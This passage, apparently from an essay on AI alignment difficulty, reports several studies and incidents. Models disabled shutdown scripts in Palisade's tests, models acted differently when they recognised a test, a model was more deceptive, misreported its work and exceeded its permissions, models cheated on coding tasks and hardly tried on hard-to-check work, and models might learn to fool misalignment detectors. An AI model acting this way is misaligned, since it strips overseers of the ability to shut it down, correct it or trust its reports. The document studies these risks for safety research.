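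Suppose a model acts covertly 13 percent of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If training only taught it to recognise 97 percent of tests, its measured rate would fall to 0.4 percent, just as it might if training had made the model more honest. Nobody has shown that o3 was such an extreme case, but OpenAI acknowledges that awareness of being tested has already affected the results of behavioural alignment evaluations.

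### Shutdown tests on language models

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, has tested something close to MIRI's shutdown problem on real models. In the test, an AI works through a series of simple maths problems on a computer. Partway through, it learns that the computer will shut down if it asks for the next problem, and it can edit the shutdown script. Palisade ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, sometimes disabled the script to finish the task. Even when models were explicitly told to leave the shutdown mechanism alone, the highest rate of interference was 97 percent of trials.

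Resistance varied a great deal between models, and so did the effect of the wording. Stronger and clearer instructions generally reduced resistance. Surprisingly, the models were less likely to obey the instruction in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than in the user's message.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models resisted shutdown because it was unclear which instruction took priority. When they told the models plainly that allowing shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, the resistance disappeared in the models they tested. Palisade's wider tests suggest that this clarification doesn't work for every model.

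These results can be used to argue both for and against the view that alignment is hard. The models interfered with shutdown because staying on helped them finish a task, as the theorists' account predicts. But one clear sentence was enough to stop some models from interfering, without any redesign of their goals. The experiments varied the instructions, not the training, so they don't show whether training would remove the remaining resistance. The models also had little to gain from staying on except finishing a few more maths problems.

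### A release test that returned both verdicts

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. The model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help. But Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and didn't always tell users honestly what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

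An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, passed, although OpenAI had by then introduced an alignment test that could block a model from use even inside the company. So some models pass OpenAI's tests and others fail. The rejection is easier to trust than the approval, because it lost OpenAI a product. A company that writes its own test, sets its own pass mark and earns money when a model passes is biased towards approval, the opposite of the bias of a theorist playing the breaker.

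The episode also gives pessimists some support, because a more capable model was more deceptive than the one before, although developers had worked on deception for years. One pessimistic account of how a careful project might fail begins the same way, with systems that keep failing the project's tests for reasons nobody understands. The developers apply local patches until a system gets through a gap in the tests. A model would pass its tests after either a real repair or a patch of that kind. To tell which had happened, outsiders would need to know what OpenAI changed and whether the same faults come back in the next model.

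### Whether past failures were technically hard

In 2025 Clara Collier, who had written a critical review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, debated one of the book's defenders online about what the history of real models shows. The defender summarised the book's case as a list of past occasions when AIs had got around people's safeguards, followed by the question of why people should expect to do better next time. Collier took this as a point about human fallibility. The defender disagreed, saying that past failures could mean either that the people were incompetent or that the problem was hard. The defender was sure it was the latter, because "many of my smartest friends have worked on these problems for many years".

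Collier replied that few cases came to mind in which people had failed to align an existing system because the problem was too hard technically. Microsoft's chatbot Sydney had threatened users, and xAI's Grok had called itself MechaHitler, but the developers fixed both. Collier blamed developers' incentives for other failures, such as a version of GPT-4 that flattered its users absurdly. Collier thought most of the rest could be fixed with a little work, since some existing models already behaved much better than others.

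A third commenter offered the best counterexamples. Several models released in 2025, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, cheated badly on some coding tasks. The companies knew this before release and couldn't fix it in time, even though it annoyed paying customers. Anthropic had also found undesirable behaviors in Claude Opus 4 that it could suppress only with patches it didn't fully trust. The commenter thought none of these problems was extremely hard, but that avoiding all such problems before every release might be.

 

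Either Collier's case or the defender's can look weak, depending on whether one counts only disasters or only repairs. In the examples they gave, developers could usually fix a particular fault once they knew about it, but couldn't reliably prevent the next one. This pattern fits mild patch resistance but doesn't show extraordinary technical difficulty. The years that the defender's friends had spent on the problem are evidence about research for future systems, not about these repairs.

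### Shallow fixes

Theorists can accept every success described so far, because they expected fixes to work for a while. The book predicts an "inevitable clash" between an AI's deep capabilities and the shallow tricks that hold it back. In one of its examples, companies used English training in 2022 to make chatbots refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, and in 2024 users were still getting around it by asking in Portuguese.

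Collier objected that calling the safeguards shallow and the capabilities deep assumes the conclusion. Anyone who describes them this way needs to explain how to tell whether a fix is deep before seeing whether it fails. The experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that depth can partly be measured. A fix that works only on the benchmark it was trained for is shallower than one that also works on unfamiliar tests and larger models. But even the larger models they tested were far weaker than the best ones available, so the experiments can't show how deep a fix has to be to keep working after a big jump in ability.

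The prediction that patches will work now and break later also limits how much current successes can show about whether alignment is easy. Suppose a fix for a measurable failure has a 95 percent chance of working on today's models if alignment is easy, and an 80 percent chance if it is hard. A success is then only about 1.2 times as likely if alignment is easy as if it is hard. Ten successes with similar methods on similar models are weaker evidence than ten independent ones, just as MIRI's first three failures were little more evidence than a single failure.

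### Which failures get fixed

The search on paper may reject fixes that work. Experiments have the opposite bias, because researchers mostly try to fix failures they can measure and are more likely to publish attempts that succeed. Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had public benchmarks. For each, they picked a model that misbehaved often enough to leave plenty of room for improvement, and they excluded cases where the model's score was close to zero.

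Suppose there are a hundred ways for an AI to go wrong, and researchers can measure half of them. They can fix 40 of the 50 measurable ones but only 5 of the other 50. The published experiments will show a success rate of 80 percent, while the true rate is 45 percent. If the unmeasured failures are also the most dangerous, even 45 percent overstates how much of the danger the fixes remove.

There are signs that this is happening. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* criticizes Anthropic's official reports for making Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 sound very well aligned when they often didn't seem so in practice. On tasks that are very hard to check, such as conceptual writing, the models hardly seemed to try. These are one user's impressions, but they concern the kind of work that benchmarks cover worst.

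Much of alignment research is work of this kind. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AIs doing such research could produce convincing results with errors that neither people nor other AIs notice. Developers would then be confident that they had aligned the next model when they hadn't. This could happen even if no AI was trying to sabotage the research. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

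### Hubinger's easy cases

Evan Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in the company's alignment methods. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he considers most current language models pretty well aligned but expects alignment to become much harder. He thinks developers could manage if they only had to train away bad behaviour they can easily detect. He compares the difficulty of that task to inventing the steam engine, and thinks the real problem could be closer in difficulty to the Apollo programme.

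Hubinger's reason is that people can still check what models do. When developers can read a transcript and see what went wrong, they can correct the fault and try again. They will lose this advantage once AIs do things too complicated for people to follow. The misaligned models found so far have also been easy to catch, because they wrote down their intentions and misbehaved openly in made-up scenarios.

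Hubinger worries most about training AIs on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business. Such training rewards gathering resources and influence, and an AI that came to want these things for its own purposes would have a reason to act aligned during training. In early 2024 he put the chance of a catastrophe from this source at 20–25 percent. By late 2025 he thought developers had barely begun such training, so the good behaviour of existing models was little evidence about the risk. That good behaviour did make him less worried that learning to predict text would by itself produce a misaligned AI, and he lowered his estimate of that danger from 5–10 percent to 1–5 percent.

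Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who later left an AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, replied that alignment is easier than people expected. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes his main argument that developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, because no single new model will be powerful enough to take over. He added that each aligned model can help align the next, which will be only slightly smarter. Sonnet's work on the early version of Opus 4.8 has since provided a small example of this.

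Hubinger agreed that this was the main hope, but answered that a misaligned model could sabotage safety research and pass its goals on to its successor without needing to take over. He also argued that the gap between one model and the next keeps growing. Another researcher disputed this because common measures of ability rise at a steady rate. Hubinger added that developers might learn to detect misalignment reliably and still have no good way to remove it. Training a model until the detector stopped flagging it might only teach the model to fool the detector.

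GPT-6.1 Astra was better at long tasks and also more deceptive and more willing to exceed its permissions, which is roughly what Hubinger feared. But OpenAI detected this behavior in testing, so it was still an easy case by his own standard.

### Results that would count for or against the theorists

Researchers can already test part of the theorists' prediction about what happens to a fix as models become more capable. They could train a model until it passes a wide range of tests, including some that its developers have never seen, then make it much more capable without changing the fix. If the old failure came back in a slightly different form, that would support the prediction, especially if the model still passed the original tests. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether their improvements last through extensive further training, so this experiment is a natural next step.

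The theorists' case would be weaker if one method, written down in advance, kept working on several generations of models, including models trained on long tasks that reward gaining power. Suppose the theorists give a fix a 30 percent chance of still working after each big jump in ability, and the optimists give it 80 percent. One success would favour the optimists by about 2.7 to 1, and three independent successes by about 19 to 1. One failure would favour the theorists by 3.5 to 1. These numbers are invented, but another fix that works only on today's models would not give either side evidence this strong.

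Researchers also have to check that their tests would detect a hidden failure. Hubinger recommends model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them. One team could mix misaligned models with ordinary ones, and a second team could try to find and repair the misaligned ones without being told which they were. If the second team kept declaring hidden schemers safe, its approval of other models would be weak evidence of their safety. If it found and repaired nearly all of them, including models that could tell when they were being tested, the theorists would have to explain why the same methods should fail on a model that became misaligned by accident.
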